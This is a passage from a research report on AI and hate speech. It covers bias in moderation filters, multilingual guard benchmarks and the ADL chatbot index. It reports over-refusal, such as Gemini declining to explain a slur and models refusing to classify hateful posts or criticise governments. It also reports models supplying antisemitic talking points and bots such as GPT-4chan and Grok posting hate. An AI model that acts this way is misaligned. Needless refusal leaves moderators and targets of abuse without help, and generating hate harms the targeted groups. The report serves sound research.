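*Lost in Moderation* found this problem in commercial services in 2024. It tested services from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, as well as Perspective, with about five million queries and found that scores often depended on group names such as "black". Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Across the services, false alarms were common for texts about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people. The false alarms about gay people in the HateBench re-run fit the same pattern.

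The services also missed hate against some of these groups, particularly implicit hate against LGBTQ people. The same detector can easily make both errors. One that reacts to the word "gay" will flag a harmless sentence containing it and pass a hateful one that uses a coded term.

Unequal error rates alone do not prove bias, because the test texts about one group may be harder to classify than those about another. The researchers therefore also wrote 34 pairs of neutral sentences that differed only in the group they named. Any provider could run this kind of check before choosing a filter, without needing access to the model.

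### Why minority dialects cause false alarms

Speakers of a minority dialect can set off a filter without mentioning any group. Some words that outsiders consider offensive are friendly or neutral within a community. The people who label training texts usually don't know who wrote a message or to whom, and those who don't know the dialect may label it hateful. A classifier trained on these labels then learns to associate hate with the spelling and grammar that appear alongside those words. *Lost in Moderation* reviews earlier research that found such a link between hate labels and features of African American English.

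A narrow training set makes this worse. According to the same review, 70% of the sexist tweets in one widely used collection came from a single author, and 90% of the racist tweets came from a single account. A classifier trained on that collection could partly learn to recognize those authors' writing habits.

Dialect bias probably affects checks on prompts more than checks on replies, because chatbots mostly answer in a standard form of the language. If so, a user who writes in African American English would repeatedly face extra false alarms, and a provider that checked only replies would largely avoid them.

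Large language models can also treat groups unequally when detecting hate speech. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added explicit or implicit signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and asked models whether each text was hateful. The added signs changed some of the models' answers, more often for some ethnicities than for others. Larger models changed their answers less often.

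A filter can be right to change its verdict based on who is speaking, such as when someone uses a reclaimed slur. The change is harder to justify when the text is an ordinary complaint about the weather.

### What translated training data leave out

A developer with few examples of hate speech in a language such as Thai can translate English ones. The translations will contain the insults that English speakers use but miss slurs that exist only in Thai. Coded terms cause even more trouble, because they depend on local puns, politicians and events. Machine translation loses an English pun on a group's name, so the filter is trained on a phrase that nobody uses.

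In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained guard models for 17 languages on 1.91 million examples. Of these, 1.47 million came from an English collection and its machine translations, which kept the English labels. The other 430,000 or so came from real conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Hate was one of the two most common categories in the English collection, while sexual material dominated the real conversations, so most of PolyGuard's examples of hate are probably translations.

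People checked 50 examples in each language. They rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average, and the majority's safety label was nearly always the same for a translation and its English original (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94). Individual reviewers agreed much less with one another about what was harmful (0.46). The check is good evidence that the translations preserved the English meaning, but it cannot show whether the data include the insults people use in Prague or Bangkok.

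The real conversations should fill some of this gap, and Kumar and colleagues found that including them made the models more reliable on varied data, such as text that mixes languages. *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of guard models for Polish, still describes significant gaps in languages with moderate amounts of training data, which fits the high false alarm rates of small multilingual guards on real Polish prompts.

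### Tests beyond English

The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, that Kumar and colleagues measured on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic and harmless texts in many languages. The scores cover toxicity in general, not just hate speech.

| System | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 97.1 | 82.0 |
| DuoGuard | 91.8 | 50.5 |
| PolyGuard (7 billion weights) | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 87.5 | 74.1 |
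| MD Judge | 85.3 | 38.6 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 84.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.5 | 44.9 |

Every system did worse outside English, with drops ranging from one point for Aegis-Defensive to 47 for MD Judge. An English score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a filter for another language. OpenAI reports that its model is more accurate than its predecessor across 40 languages, but the model could still have a 13-point gap between English and the rest.

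PolyGuard covers 17 languages, but Thai is the only one from Southeast Asia. Indonesian and Vietnamese are missing, as is Persian. On a set of toxic Thai tweets, Aegis-Defensive caught 67%, Llama Guard 3 caught 11.5%, DuoGuard 9% and MD Judge less than 1%. *PL-Guard* lists Thai among the eight languages that Llama Guard supports, so official support for a language does not guarantee good detection. Llama Guard 3 also caught only 40% of toxic texts in a comparable English set, probably because its rules target dangerous content more than rudeness. That difference in definition would also partly explain its weak result in Thai. The Thai test contained only toxic texts, so it cannot measure false alarms.

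Newer guards score higher on PolyGuard's own test of chatbot replies. According to Lenin and colleagues, the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 reached an F1 of 83.1 across the 17 languages, compared with 78.1 for the best competing model, a version of Qwen3Guard. PolyGuard had scored 74.1. This version of HaloGuard had an advantage because it was trained on PolyGuard's training data. The test covers all kinds of harm and consists of translations from English, so even a perfect score would not show that a filter can detect local slurs.

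Arabic poses a further problem because most people write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic but chat in a regional variety. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 8,270 harmful prompts in the standard language and in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic, making 49,620 in all. Hate speech is one of the 12 categories. They checked guard models against human labels, then used them to judge the replies of Arabic language models, including Fanar 2 and ALLaM 2, to these prompts.

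The first measure, Dialect Shift, is the change in a model's rate of unsafe replies, averaged over the categories, between Modern Standard Arabic and a regional variety. The second is the change in one category minus the Dialect Shift. Suppose a model's average rate rises from 10% to 14% in Moroccan Arabic, while its rate for hate speech rises from 8% to 20%. The Dialect Shift is 4 points and the rate for hate speech rose by 12, so the deviation for hate speech is 8 points. A provider that looked only at the average would miss most of the increase for hate speech.

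A model's results in Modern Standard Arabic did not predict whether it would do better or worse in a regional variety, or by how much. Results for some categories also got worse, which the averages did not show. But the models ranked in much the same order across varieties, so a test in the standard language can still help a developer choose between them.

These results mainly concern how chatbots reply and are weaker evidence of how well filters detect hate. A guard that misread a dialect could also make a chatbot look safer or more dangerous than it was. Abdelnasser and colleagues argue that people often express ideas about religion or honor indirectly in Arabic, so filters trained on translations can both miss hate and raise false alarms. The benchmark puts the same requests into every variety, so it is less suited to finding insults that exist in only one.

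### One threshold or many?

A provider can apply one threshold to everyone or vary it by language, community or user. Mistral lets developers set a threshold for each category of harm. Twitch lets each streamer choose how strict the filters are, and viewers can turn on filters of their own.

A single threshold is easy to state and to check, since anyone can send the same sentence from two accounts and compare the results. The provider doesn't have to guess a user's ethnicity or religion, which would be intrusive and often wrong, and nobody gains by pretending to belong to a group. With local settings, a community that dislikes a minority may well choose a threshold that lets through hate against that minority.

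Setting separate thresholds properly also takes a lot of labeling. To measure a recall of about 80% to within five percentage points, a provider needs roughly 250 hateful texts. If hate is as rare as the 0.29% found in a day of tweets, the provider would have to label about 85,000 randomly chosen texts to find that many, or more than 1.4 million for 17 languages. Searching for likely hate first would reduce the work but could miss implicit hate. Mistral and OpenAI both warn that model updates may require new thresholds, so providers would have to repeat some of this work.

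Supporters of local settings can reply that a single threshold does not protect everyone equally. In the tests for *Lost in Moderation*, Perspective missed 21% of the hateful texts in a collection of mostly explicit comments and 75% of those in ToxiGen. It wrongly flagged only about 1% of ToxiGen's harmless texts and usually scored the hateful ones higher than the harmless ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts with a modest increase in false alarms. If a filter scores hateful Thai texts lower than equally hateful English ones, a single threshold protects Thai speakers less.

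Communities also have different needs. A support forum for gay teenagers may want to allow reclaimed words that a homework helper for young children would block. The forum's members know how they use those words, which an outside provider usually doesn't.

Changing the threshold cannot fix a filter that ranks texts wrongly. If it scores a friendly use of a reclaimed slur at 0.9 and a polite call for deportations at 0.2, any threshold low enough to block the call for deportations will also block the friendly slur. A provider also cannot make every kind of error equal across languages when hateful texts are more common in some than in others. Suppose a filter catches 80% of hateful texts and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones in each of two languages. If 1% of texts are hateful in the first language and 0.1% in the second, about 62% of its flags will be correct in the first and only 14% in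 the second.

For chatbots, the argument for setting thresholds by language seems stronger than the argument for a single threshold. A provider can usually identify the language from the text, measure the errors in each language and publish the results without asking who the user is. It could keep one definition of hate speech and adjust the thresholds so that the filter catches a similar share of it in each language, as long as false alarms stay tolerable.

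Thresholds based on a user's presumed identity are much harder to justify than thresholds users choose for themselves. User-chosen settings suit private conversations, where a historian might want a looser filter and a person who has suffered abuse might want a stricter one. They should not control what a chatbot posts in public, because the people who read those posts have not chosen the settings.

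## How do today's chatbots respond to hateful requests?

Leading chatbots now usually decline explicit requests for hate speech. They are less reliable when a hateful claim is part of an ordinary task, such as summarizing an article, or when the user writes in a language other than English. The most detailed recent tests cover antisemitism, and chatbots may respond differently to hatred of other groups.

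### Five ways to respond

If a user pastes in a leaflet claiming that Roma families live by stealing, a chatbot can respond in five basic ways, depending partly on what the user asks for.

| Response | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | "I can't help with that." | Someone trying to understand or report the leaflet gets no help |
| Rebut | Explains why the claim is false | The user may already know this and want something else |
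| Answer neutrally | Sets out what the leaflet's supporters and critics say | A prejudice looks like a respectable opinion |
| Transform the text | Translates the leaflet into English | The leaflet can reach new readers |
| Comply | Writes a second leaflet | There is now more hate speech |

A chatbot can combine these responses, for example by translating the leaflet and adding that its claim is false. The right choice depends on why the user is asking. A Roma man who wants to report the leaflet to the police needs an accurate translation, while a neighbor who wants to print more copies should get no help. Often the chatbot's only evidence of the user's purpose is the user's explanation.

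Neutral answers that would be harmless separately can also be dangerous together. In December 2025, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, published a study in which researchers asked leading models for the addresses of synagogues and nearby gun stores. Several of the models gave dangerous responses, according to Jewish Insider (2026).

Models have differed a lot in how they respond to hateful messages. Piot and Parapar (2024), in *Decoding Hate*, sent hateful sentences to seven models without instructions, and people labeled 1,600 of the replies. On one set of sentences, 96% of the replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 were counter-speech. Google's Gemini Pro ended the exchange 81% of the time, by declining or returning an error message. Llama 2 replied with further hate speech 80% of the time.

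That last figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because the researchers chose sentences to which at least one model had given an apparently hateful reply. The same version of Llama 2 almost never wrote replies flagged for hate in the LMSYS-Chat-1M log. In the study, it received a bare sentence with no instructions, so it may have continued the text instead of answering it.

The study also shows why people need to check automatic labels. A classifier labeled 16% of GPT-3.5's replies to the full set hateful, but people found almost only counter-speech in the sample they checked. The classifier had probably mislabeled some rebuttals as hate.

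### What the written rules allow

Besides their usage policies for customers, some providers publish documents describing how the model should behave. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, notes that OpenAI maintains a detailed specification and that Anthropic trains Claude using a "constitution" of principles. The table compares OpenAI's specification with Anthropic's usage policy, so some of the differences reflect the documents' different purposes.

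| Task involving hateful material | OpenAI's *Model Spec*, October 2025 | Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Education | The model may quote it in a critical or analytical context | The section on hate states no exception |
| Fiction | The rule on hate doesn't mention fiction | Fiction is an exception to the ban on impersonation, but not to the ban on hate |
| Translation | The model may translate text the user supplies | The section on hate states no exception |
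| Analysis and moderation | The model may classify or summarize text the user supplies | Moderation is an exception to the rules on surveillance and censorship, but not to the ban on hate |

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanizes a protected group. Neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can switch this rule off, but they have more control over ordinary rudeness. In one example, a computer science professor asks the model to make fun of him for being short and balding, and the model should do so.

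In two other examples, the user wants an advertisement for a roommate. The model should write it as requested if the user wants to exclude parents, but if the user wants to exclude white people, it should explain that it can't include this condition and write the rest. If a user asks for reasons to put Christians into camps, the model should decline but offer to discuss religion's role in public life or the history of religious persecution.

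The educational exception depends on how the model presents the material. Suppose a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", along with an explanation of why it is harmful. The model may quote a 1930s leaflet if it labels the quotation as propaganda and explains how it dehumanizes people. The model breaks the rule if it gives the same quotation and adds only that the slogan was common at the time.

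The exception for text that users supply is broader. The model may translate, summarize or classify the text or correct its grammar, but may not add new hateful content or fetch the text from a link. OpenAI reasons that users already have the text and could process it with other tools. The exception protects moderators and people who have received abuse, but it also seems to let someone improve the grammar of a racist leaflet or translate it for a wider audience. OpenAI relies on monitoring and blocking outside the model to deal with this kind of misuse.

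OpenAI has since revised the document. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*, which matters for questions such as "Why do Roma steal?" According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI reorganized the document on October 29 around five values, including harm minimization and human agency, and changed some default behavior, so some of the 2025 examples may no longer match the current rules.

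Anthropic's policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. It has no educational exception, but it doesn't require Claude to refuse a history teacher who asks about a slur, because explaining a slur does not "incite, facilitate, or promote" hateful behavior. If Claude did decline, however, the teacher could not cite a sentence in the policy that permits the request. Anthropic tells users that its real-time safeguards may block some outputs and that a block does not in itself mean they broke the policy.

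xAI has taken a different approach with Grok's published instructions, as the July 2025 line about "politically incorrect" claims shows.

### The ADL AI Index

The broadest recent comparison of chatbots' replies is ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). Between August and October 2025, ADL researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models on 37 topics covering prejudice against Jews, prejudice against Zionists or Zionism, and extremism. The researchers tried to act like average users rather than people deliberately seeking harmful content. Human and AI evaluators assessed the replies.

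| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

The evaluators judged how well a model recognized and countered a harmful claim, so a reply could lose points just for failing to object. Grok's score of 21 therefore does not mean that it wrote hate speech 79% of the time. In one test, researchers asked for a summary of an article denying the Holocaust, along with talking points to support it. An ADL director told the news agency JNS in *'Early enough' to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem* that models scored higher if they refused and explained why, and lower if they complied.

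The five types of chat were survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, document summaries and images. On average, models did best on survey questions and worst on summaries. In some summaries, the models gave arguments for hateful theories, such as the idea that Jews control the financial system, without any counterargument or sign that the theories were harmful.

The difference probably comes from what each task requires. A survey question usually puts the claim directly to the model, which has to take a position. A summary is supposed to report what a document says, and users normally want it to be faithful and free of commentary. The gap can be wide. Grok detected bias at high rates in survey questions despite its low overall score, according to Ground News' *ADL finds Grok is the worst AI chatbot at countering antisemitism*.

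Some summaries that lost points may have followed their developer's rules. OpenAI's 2025 rules allow a plain summary of a Holocaust-denial article if the user supplies the text. A moderator sorting 200 such articles might want a plain summary of each. Talking points differ from summaries because they add new arguments for a hateful claim. Adding one sentence to a summary to correct the article would satisfy ADL's main concern without making the summary less useful.

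Models also produced hateful material in response to fairly simple requests. One wrote a YouTube script that blamed "Jewish-controlled central banks" for every major economic collapse. When researchers uploaded a magazine cover claiming that Zionists were behind the September 11 attacks and asked for supporting talking points, many models supplied them.

All six models did worst on extremism. The ADL director, Daniel Kelley, suggested to JNS that AI companies are focusing on catastrophic harms such as bombs and chemical weapons and giving less attention to the characteristics of particular extremist movements.

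The announcement of the index doesn't mention any test of whether the models refused legitimate questions about Jews, Israel or extremism. Without such a test, an overcautious model could look better than it is. The ranking has also changed quickly. *Study*, a Times of Israel article, reports that in ADL's March 2025 test of four models, Gemini did best and Llama worst, while Claude and ChatGPT showed significant anti-Israel bias. Both the models and the tests differed between the two rankings.

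Companies have since replaced most of the models in ADL's index. The version of Claude in the index was Claude Sonnet 4, according to Ground News. OpenAI removed GPT-5 and GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and the service now runs GPT-6. Newer versions of Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok appear in EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity*, which gives 17 models preliminary scores from 60 to 81. The scores cover human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and socially harmful actions, but none measures hate speech separately, so they can't show whether the gaps in the index have closed.

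### Should anti-Zionist statements count?

The most disputed part of ADL's index is its category for anti-Zionist content, which ADL defines as antisemitism that targets Zionists or Zionism. ADL assesses this separately from older stereotypes about Jews, a category that The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* (2026) describes as traditional antisemitism directed at individual Jews.

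The argument for including it is that people often use "Zionist" as a coded word for "Jew". The magazine cover about September 11, for example, repeats an old story about a secret Jewish plot with one word changed. A test that ignored such cases would miss a common kind of implicit hate.

The argument against treating opposition to Zionism as prejudice is that Zionism is a political movement, which people can oppose without disliking Jews. Some Jews oppose it too. A model that treated every such opinion as prejudice would take sides in a political dispute. The United Nations definition of hate speech excludes attacks on states, and many people likewise don't consider criticism of Israel hate speech.

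Both arguments are right about some statements. "Zionists secretly run the banks" is a conspiracy theory about Jews, while "Israel should become a single state with equal rights for Palestinians" is a political position, even if others strongly object to it. How useful the anti-Zionist score is therefore depends on how many prompts resemble each example. The overall scores combine all three areas, so readers who reject ADL's approach to Zionism can compare the models on the anti-Jewish category alone, where they generally did better.

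### The same question in English and Persian

In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, ADL put eight questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in English and Persian. It published the results on July 8. Every model was less willing to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English, according to the press release *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026).

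When asked in English whether recent American behavior toward Iran had been "Jewlike", Gemini identified the word as antisemitic, but when asked in Persian, it mostly discussed national interests and military strategy. The word is a common insult in everyday Persian, and ADL's report *Lost in Translation* suggests that models learn it from texts that use it without comment. English has far more writing that identifies and rejects antisemitism.

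Grok's answers were also weaker in Persian. Asked in English whether President Trump was acting as a puppet for the Jews, it answered that there was no credible evidence and called the idea an antisemitic conspiracy theory. One Persian answer was that Trump was not a puppet, at least "not in the simple, conspiracy-driven sense of the term". A reader could easily conclude from this that the theory was partly true.

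Some differences between the English and Persian answers were unrelated to attitudes to Jews. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in Persian. Gemini's English answers about American deaths in the war mentioned actual casualties, while its Persian answers discussed the war as something that might happen. ADL treats these as gaps in knowledge and argues that a model able to answer accurately in English should be able to do so in Persian.

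The missing links are the strongest evidence because anyone can count them. Judgments about tone are less certain. ADL translated the Persian answers with another Gemini model, and a native speaker reviewed a random sample of 20. The analysts knew the original language of each answer, and they mostly describe patterns as "frequent" or "rare" instead of giving numbers. ADL reports 800 responses, but asking four models eight questions ten times in two languages would produce 640. The version of ChatGPT is unclear because ADL lists it as GPT-5, which OpenAI had withdrawn from ChatGPT the month before.

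At least one answer that ADL presents as too soft is defensible. When asked in Persian whether Iran spreads antisemitism, Gemini replied that it depends on the definition, and that Iranian officials' rhetoric qualifies under the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition, which some people reject. This answer is less direct than the English ones but informative and reasonably accurate. The "Jewlike" and "puppet" answers are much clearer failures.

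### Stereotypes in harmless replies

A chatbot can also repeat prejudice when nobody has mentioned it. *From Myth to Model*, a 2026 study by the Israeli researchers Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman, looked for stereotypes about Jews in fictional biographies written by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model produced 252 names for Jewish and non-Jewish Americans aged 18 to 80 and wrote a biography of about 100 words for each. The researchers then removed the names and any references to religion, and had AI models rate the characters.

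Characters with Jewish names came across as more competent, privileged, dominant and obsessive, but less warm and likable, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes*. The pattern also appeared with DeepSeek-V3 and a Mistral model. Asked which famous fictional characters the profiles resembled, the models named Sherlock Holmes, Tony Stark and Michael Corleone, the mafia boss in *The Godfather*. Hundreds of American readers who saw the biographies without names noticed the same differences, according to Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026).

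The instructions probably strengthened the effect, because they had the model write as a novelist skilled at matching names to character traits and give each person three good and three bad traits. A request for a plain biography might produce a weaker pattern. The main models are also old.

None of this is hate speech under the usual definitions. A biography of an ambitious financial analyst named Zachary Oppenheimer doesn't attack anyone, so a filter should pass it. The prejudice shows only across many biographies, so developers have to compare large numbers of replies to find it. The prejudice could matter if a company used such a model to compare job applicants, although the study did not test this.

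### What about other groups?

ADL's results cannot be applied directly to hatred of Muslims, Black people, Roma or LGBT people. A model may have learned from the large English literature on antisemitism to reject stereotypes about Jewish bankers, but have been trained on much less text about stereotypes of Roma. The Persian results suggest that this kind of background material matters.

The HateBench re-run is the closest equivalent that covers a wider range of targets. GPT-5-nano wrote no hate speech about any group in it, but the requests were short and blunt, so the results don't show whether the model would summarize an anti-Muslim article without comment or supply arguments for a conspiracy theory about migrants. Some requests asked for praise, so a few of the model's many refusals may have been unnecessary.

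OpenAI's published figures for hate and harassment are not much help either, because they don't separate the groups targeted.

Gutman suspects that the biography method would reveal similarly troubling portraits of many other groups. The study notes that language models have also shown bias against Black people and women, according to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*. ADL's five types of chat would also be easy to adapt to other groups. Researchers could write matching false claims about several groups, present each as a survey question, an article to summarize and a picture, and compare the replies. They would need people from each group to help write the claims, since simply swapping one group's name for another's would produce stereotypes that nobody believes.

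### Is it better to rebut or refuse?

Kelley told JNS that chatbots should not only reject hateful prompts but also add context and push back against harmful ideas. This makes intuitive sense, because a bare refusal gives the user no reason to doubt a hateful claim and may even suggest that the company is hiding something.

The available experiments don't show that rebuttal works better than refusal. Piot and Parapar gave Llama 2 and Mistral two kinds of instructions, one to counter hate speech and the other to stop. Both greatly reduced hate speech in the models' own replies, but the instruction to stop reduced it more. A model that argues has more opportunities to write something hateful than one that declines. The experiment measured only what the models wrote, and no users took part.

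Piot and Parapar cite research on people showing that counter-speech can prevent incivility in online conversations, but that some counter-speech provokes more of it. They call the best response to hate speech an open question. The link between refusals and later abuse in the LMSYS-Chat-1M log is only a correlation. Some participants in *Taming Toxic Talk* seemed to welcome a chatbot's suggestions, but the study doesn't show that they would have reacted worse to a refusal.

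A better experiment would randomly assign people who believe a hateful claim to a chatbot that refuses to discuss it, rebuts it or answers neutrally. Researchers would ask about the participants' beliefs before the chat and again some weeks later. They would also need to count the people who quit the chat.

Even if rebuttal proved better than refusal on average, the model would still have to do it well. Grok's Persian answer about Trump rejected the word "puppet" but accepted much of the story behind it, and a refusal would probably have done less harm. Rebuttal seems most worthwhile when the model knows the subject and other people can read the exchange, as on X, because it may help them even if the user ignores it.

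When a user directly asks for hate speech, the model can combine the two approaches by declining to write it, briefly explaining why, and offering something useful, as OpenAI recommends in its examples. OpenAI also advises against lecturing users who seem drawn to extremism. If someone says they are thinking of joining the Islamic State because it defends tradition, the model should describe the group's violence, mention the legal consequences and suggest talking to a trusted person.

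### What over-refusal costs

Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Models are especially likely to do this with requests about hate speech, since people who study, moderate or receive hate speech have to quote it.

Researchers need examples of hateful text to test their filters. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model may classify tweets that a researcher supplies but should not produce new disallowed material, even for research that seems legitimate. This precaution is reasonable because anyone can claim to be a researcher. But if researchers can get hateful examples only from older open models, they can't test their filters as well on the more fluent hate speech that a newer model could write after a successful jailbreak.

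When a model declines to classify a hateful post, as Llama 2 and Claude 2 did in 2023, moderators lose time and may have to read more of the worst material themselves. If a moderation system counts each refusal as "hateful", it may remove counter-speech that quotes a slur.

Refusals and softened answers can do the most personal harm to targets of abuse. A woman who asks for a translation of a threatening message may need the exact words to decide whether she is in danger. A softened translation could mislead her, and a refusal could make her feel that she had done something wrong. One of Gemini's English replies to the "Jewlike" question was similarly unhelpful, saying that its safety guidelines prohibited it from engaging with identity-based slurs. Other replies to the same question explained why the word was offensive, which would have been more informative for someone who had grown up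 hearing it in Persian.

Refusals can also restrict political speech. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech rules and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones. The requests concerned governments, not identity groups, so these figures don't measure refusals over hate speech. But a model that often refuses to criticize a repressive government may also refuse to help members of a minority describe how that government persecutes them.

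Developers could measure how often models refuse legitimate requests by pairing each hateful request with a legitimate one that contains the same words. For example, they could pair "Write a leaflet like this one about Roma" with "Translate this leaflet so I can report it." A model would pass only if it declined the first and helped with the second. Adding such pairs to ADL's index would make it harder for a model to score well just by refusing.

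## What harm follows when hateful output leaves the chat?

Hateful AI-generated images and videos have drawn tens of millions of views on social media, and bots have posted hateful text that nobody checked first. It is unclear how much damage this has done. Studies link hate speech in general to depression, prejudice and violence, but almost none tested AI-generated material.

Hateful output can reach other people in four ways. A user may copy it to a platform, or a bot may post it directly, as Grok did on X. A chatbot may repeat the same claim to many people in separate private chats, and generated text may end up in the training data of a later model. Researchers and journalists have documented many cases of copying and automatic posting. There is much less evidence on private chats and training data.

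### GPT-4chan

The best-known early case of automatic posting is GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained in 2022 on three years of posts from /pol/, 4chan's politics board. He then released it as ten bots on the same board. They wrote 15,000 posts in 24 hours, according to Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*. Kilcher estimated that this was more than 10% of the board's posts that day. The Next Web reported that after an upgrade and another day of posting, the total passed 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

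Many readers mistook the bots for people, according to Fortune (2022). Some users suspected a bot, while others blamed undercover government officials. The biggest clue was that one bot kept posting empty replies. People on /pol/ do this too, but they usually attach an image, which the bot couldn't do. Its hateful language didn't help users identify it, because everyone around it wrote the same way.

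AI ethicists called the project irresponsible human experimentation and said it had further polarized an already toxic forum. Kilcher called it a "prank" in a Verge interview reproduced in the AI Incident Database, and said bots and very bad language are "completely expected on /pol/". Kilcher also challenged critics to name a concrete instance of harm.

Neither side had measurements, and nobody compared the users' later posts with their earlier ones, so the lack of documented harm is weak evidence that there was none. /pol/ is also among the places where extra hate is least likely to change anything. The same ten bots could have made a support forum for gay teenagers unusable within hours.

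### Images and videos on social media

It is seldom clear whether a person or a model wrote a text post. AI-generated images and videos are easier to identify because they often carry a watermark, a platform's AI label or visible mistakes, so most counts of AI-generated hate cover only images and videos.

The largest collection is in the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025). Its researchers picked 297 accounts with large followings and a record of hateful posts, and searched them for AI-generated images and videos attacking Muslims. For *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), analysts at CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, searched five platforms with keywords and detection software, then checked each post by hand.

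In July 2025, Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views* described TikTok videos that users had apparently made with Veo 3, a Google video generator released that May. Many showed Black people as monkeys or criminals. The researchers identified the videos by a "Veo" label, captions and usernames, obvious errors such as gibberish text, and lengths of no more than eight seconds, Veo's limit.

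Other accounts use invented people. Combat Antisemitism Movement (2026) found AI-generated "rabbis" on Instagram who portray Jews as obsessed with money. Its researchers later found more on TikTok but analyzed only 24 videos from four of those accounts, according to Campaign Against Antisemitism's *Report exposes network of AI-generated rabbis spreading antisemitic propaganda on TikTok* (2026).

| Source | Main target | What it counted | Reach |
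|---|---|---|---|
| Center for the Study of Organized Hate | Muslims in India | 1,326 images and videos, May 2023 to May 2025 | 24.5 million views |
| CyberWell | Jews | 307 videos, images and songs, January 2025 to February 2026 | 30.3 million views |
| Media Matters | Black people | Examples only, with no total | 14.2 million views for the most popular video |
| Combat Antisemitism Movement | Jews | 12 fake rabbis on Instagram | 2.1 million followers |
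| Campaign Against Antisemitism | Jews | 49 fake rabbis on TikTok | More than 950,000 followers |

All five organizations campaign against hatred or monitor the media, and none drew a random sample. Their figures show that hateful AI videos can reach a large audience, but they don't measure what share of AI videos are hateful or what share of hate speech comes from AI. View counts can also exceed the number of viewers, because one person may watch a video several times, and they include people who were disgusted by it.

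The Indian report's headline figure is 27.3 million "engagements", but about 90% of these are views, nearly all from X. Instagram drew more likes, comments and shares than X, with 1.8 million against about 772,000.

A few creators can account for much of the audience. In CyberWell's collection, one Instagram account that made fake news segments posted about 17 of the 307 items but drew about 5.6 million views, 18.6% of the total. One creator also made "Boom, Boom, Tel Aviv", a song celebrating violence against Jews. Other users spread it across all the major platforms in June 2025, during Israel's war with Iran.

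Platforms removed 63.5% of the posts that CyberWell found. The rate was 88.2% on TikTok, 67% on Meta's platforms, 28.1% on YouTube and 20% on X. Platforms removed 87.3% of the posts that called for or glorified violence, but those posts had drawn about a third of all views, close to their share of the collection. CyberWell concludes that removal often came late, which is likely, but it gives no removal times. Platforms might also have removed fewer posts without CyberWell, which is an official flagger for Meta, TikTok and YouTube and had reported the song. In India, by contrast, platforms removed only one of the 187 posts reported to them.

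The posts that stayed online were mostly implicit, using humor, stereotypes or a disclaimer such as "#satire". One trend began as a comment that used the phrase "promised 3,000 years ago" to mock Jews' historical connection to Israel. In July 2025, users turned it into videos with Veo 3, and people then used the videos in comment sections to mock victims of antisemitic attacks.

AI can also fabricate people who seem to confirm a stereotype, so viewers may believe that a real rabbi has confirmed an old slander. During the US government shutdown in November 2025, users made videos with OpenAI's Sora of nonexistent Black women bragging about selling their food stamps, and Fox News reported them as real before correcting the story (Greene, 2026, *AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions*). Even obvious fakes can seem to carry authority. Under one of the monkey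 videos, a comment with more than 2,000 likes joked that "even AI" was tired of Black people, as if the model had reached that view on its own rather than followed a user's request.

AI-generated videos can attract hate speech even when they aren't hateful themselves. In *Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception*, Brolich and Neovesky (2026) studied TikTok videos that use AI to show historical events from the perspective of someone living at the time. Videos about the Holocaust drew disproportionately more hate speech and disinformation in the comments than videos about the Black Death. This shows that the topic affects the response, but the study can't tell us whether the use of AI does too, because it didn't include Holocaust videos made without AI.

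### Private chats and training data

Nobody has measured how many people have become more prejudiced after talking to a chatbot. ADL's tests show that some models supply arguments for hateful theories, and related experiments, though not on hate speech, suggest that users might absorb such arguments. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student writing, cites research in which politically biased models moved people's opinions toward the models' positions. Biased autocomplete suggestions had a similar effect, often without users noticing.

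The influence can also reduce hostility. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026), conversations with models made people more supportive of refugees. Models could presumably make people less supportive if someone instructed them to. Other readers can object to a public post, but private chats lack that safeguard.

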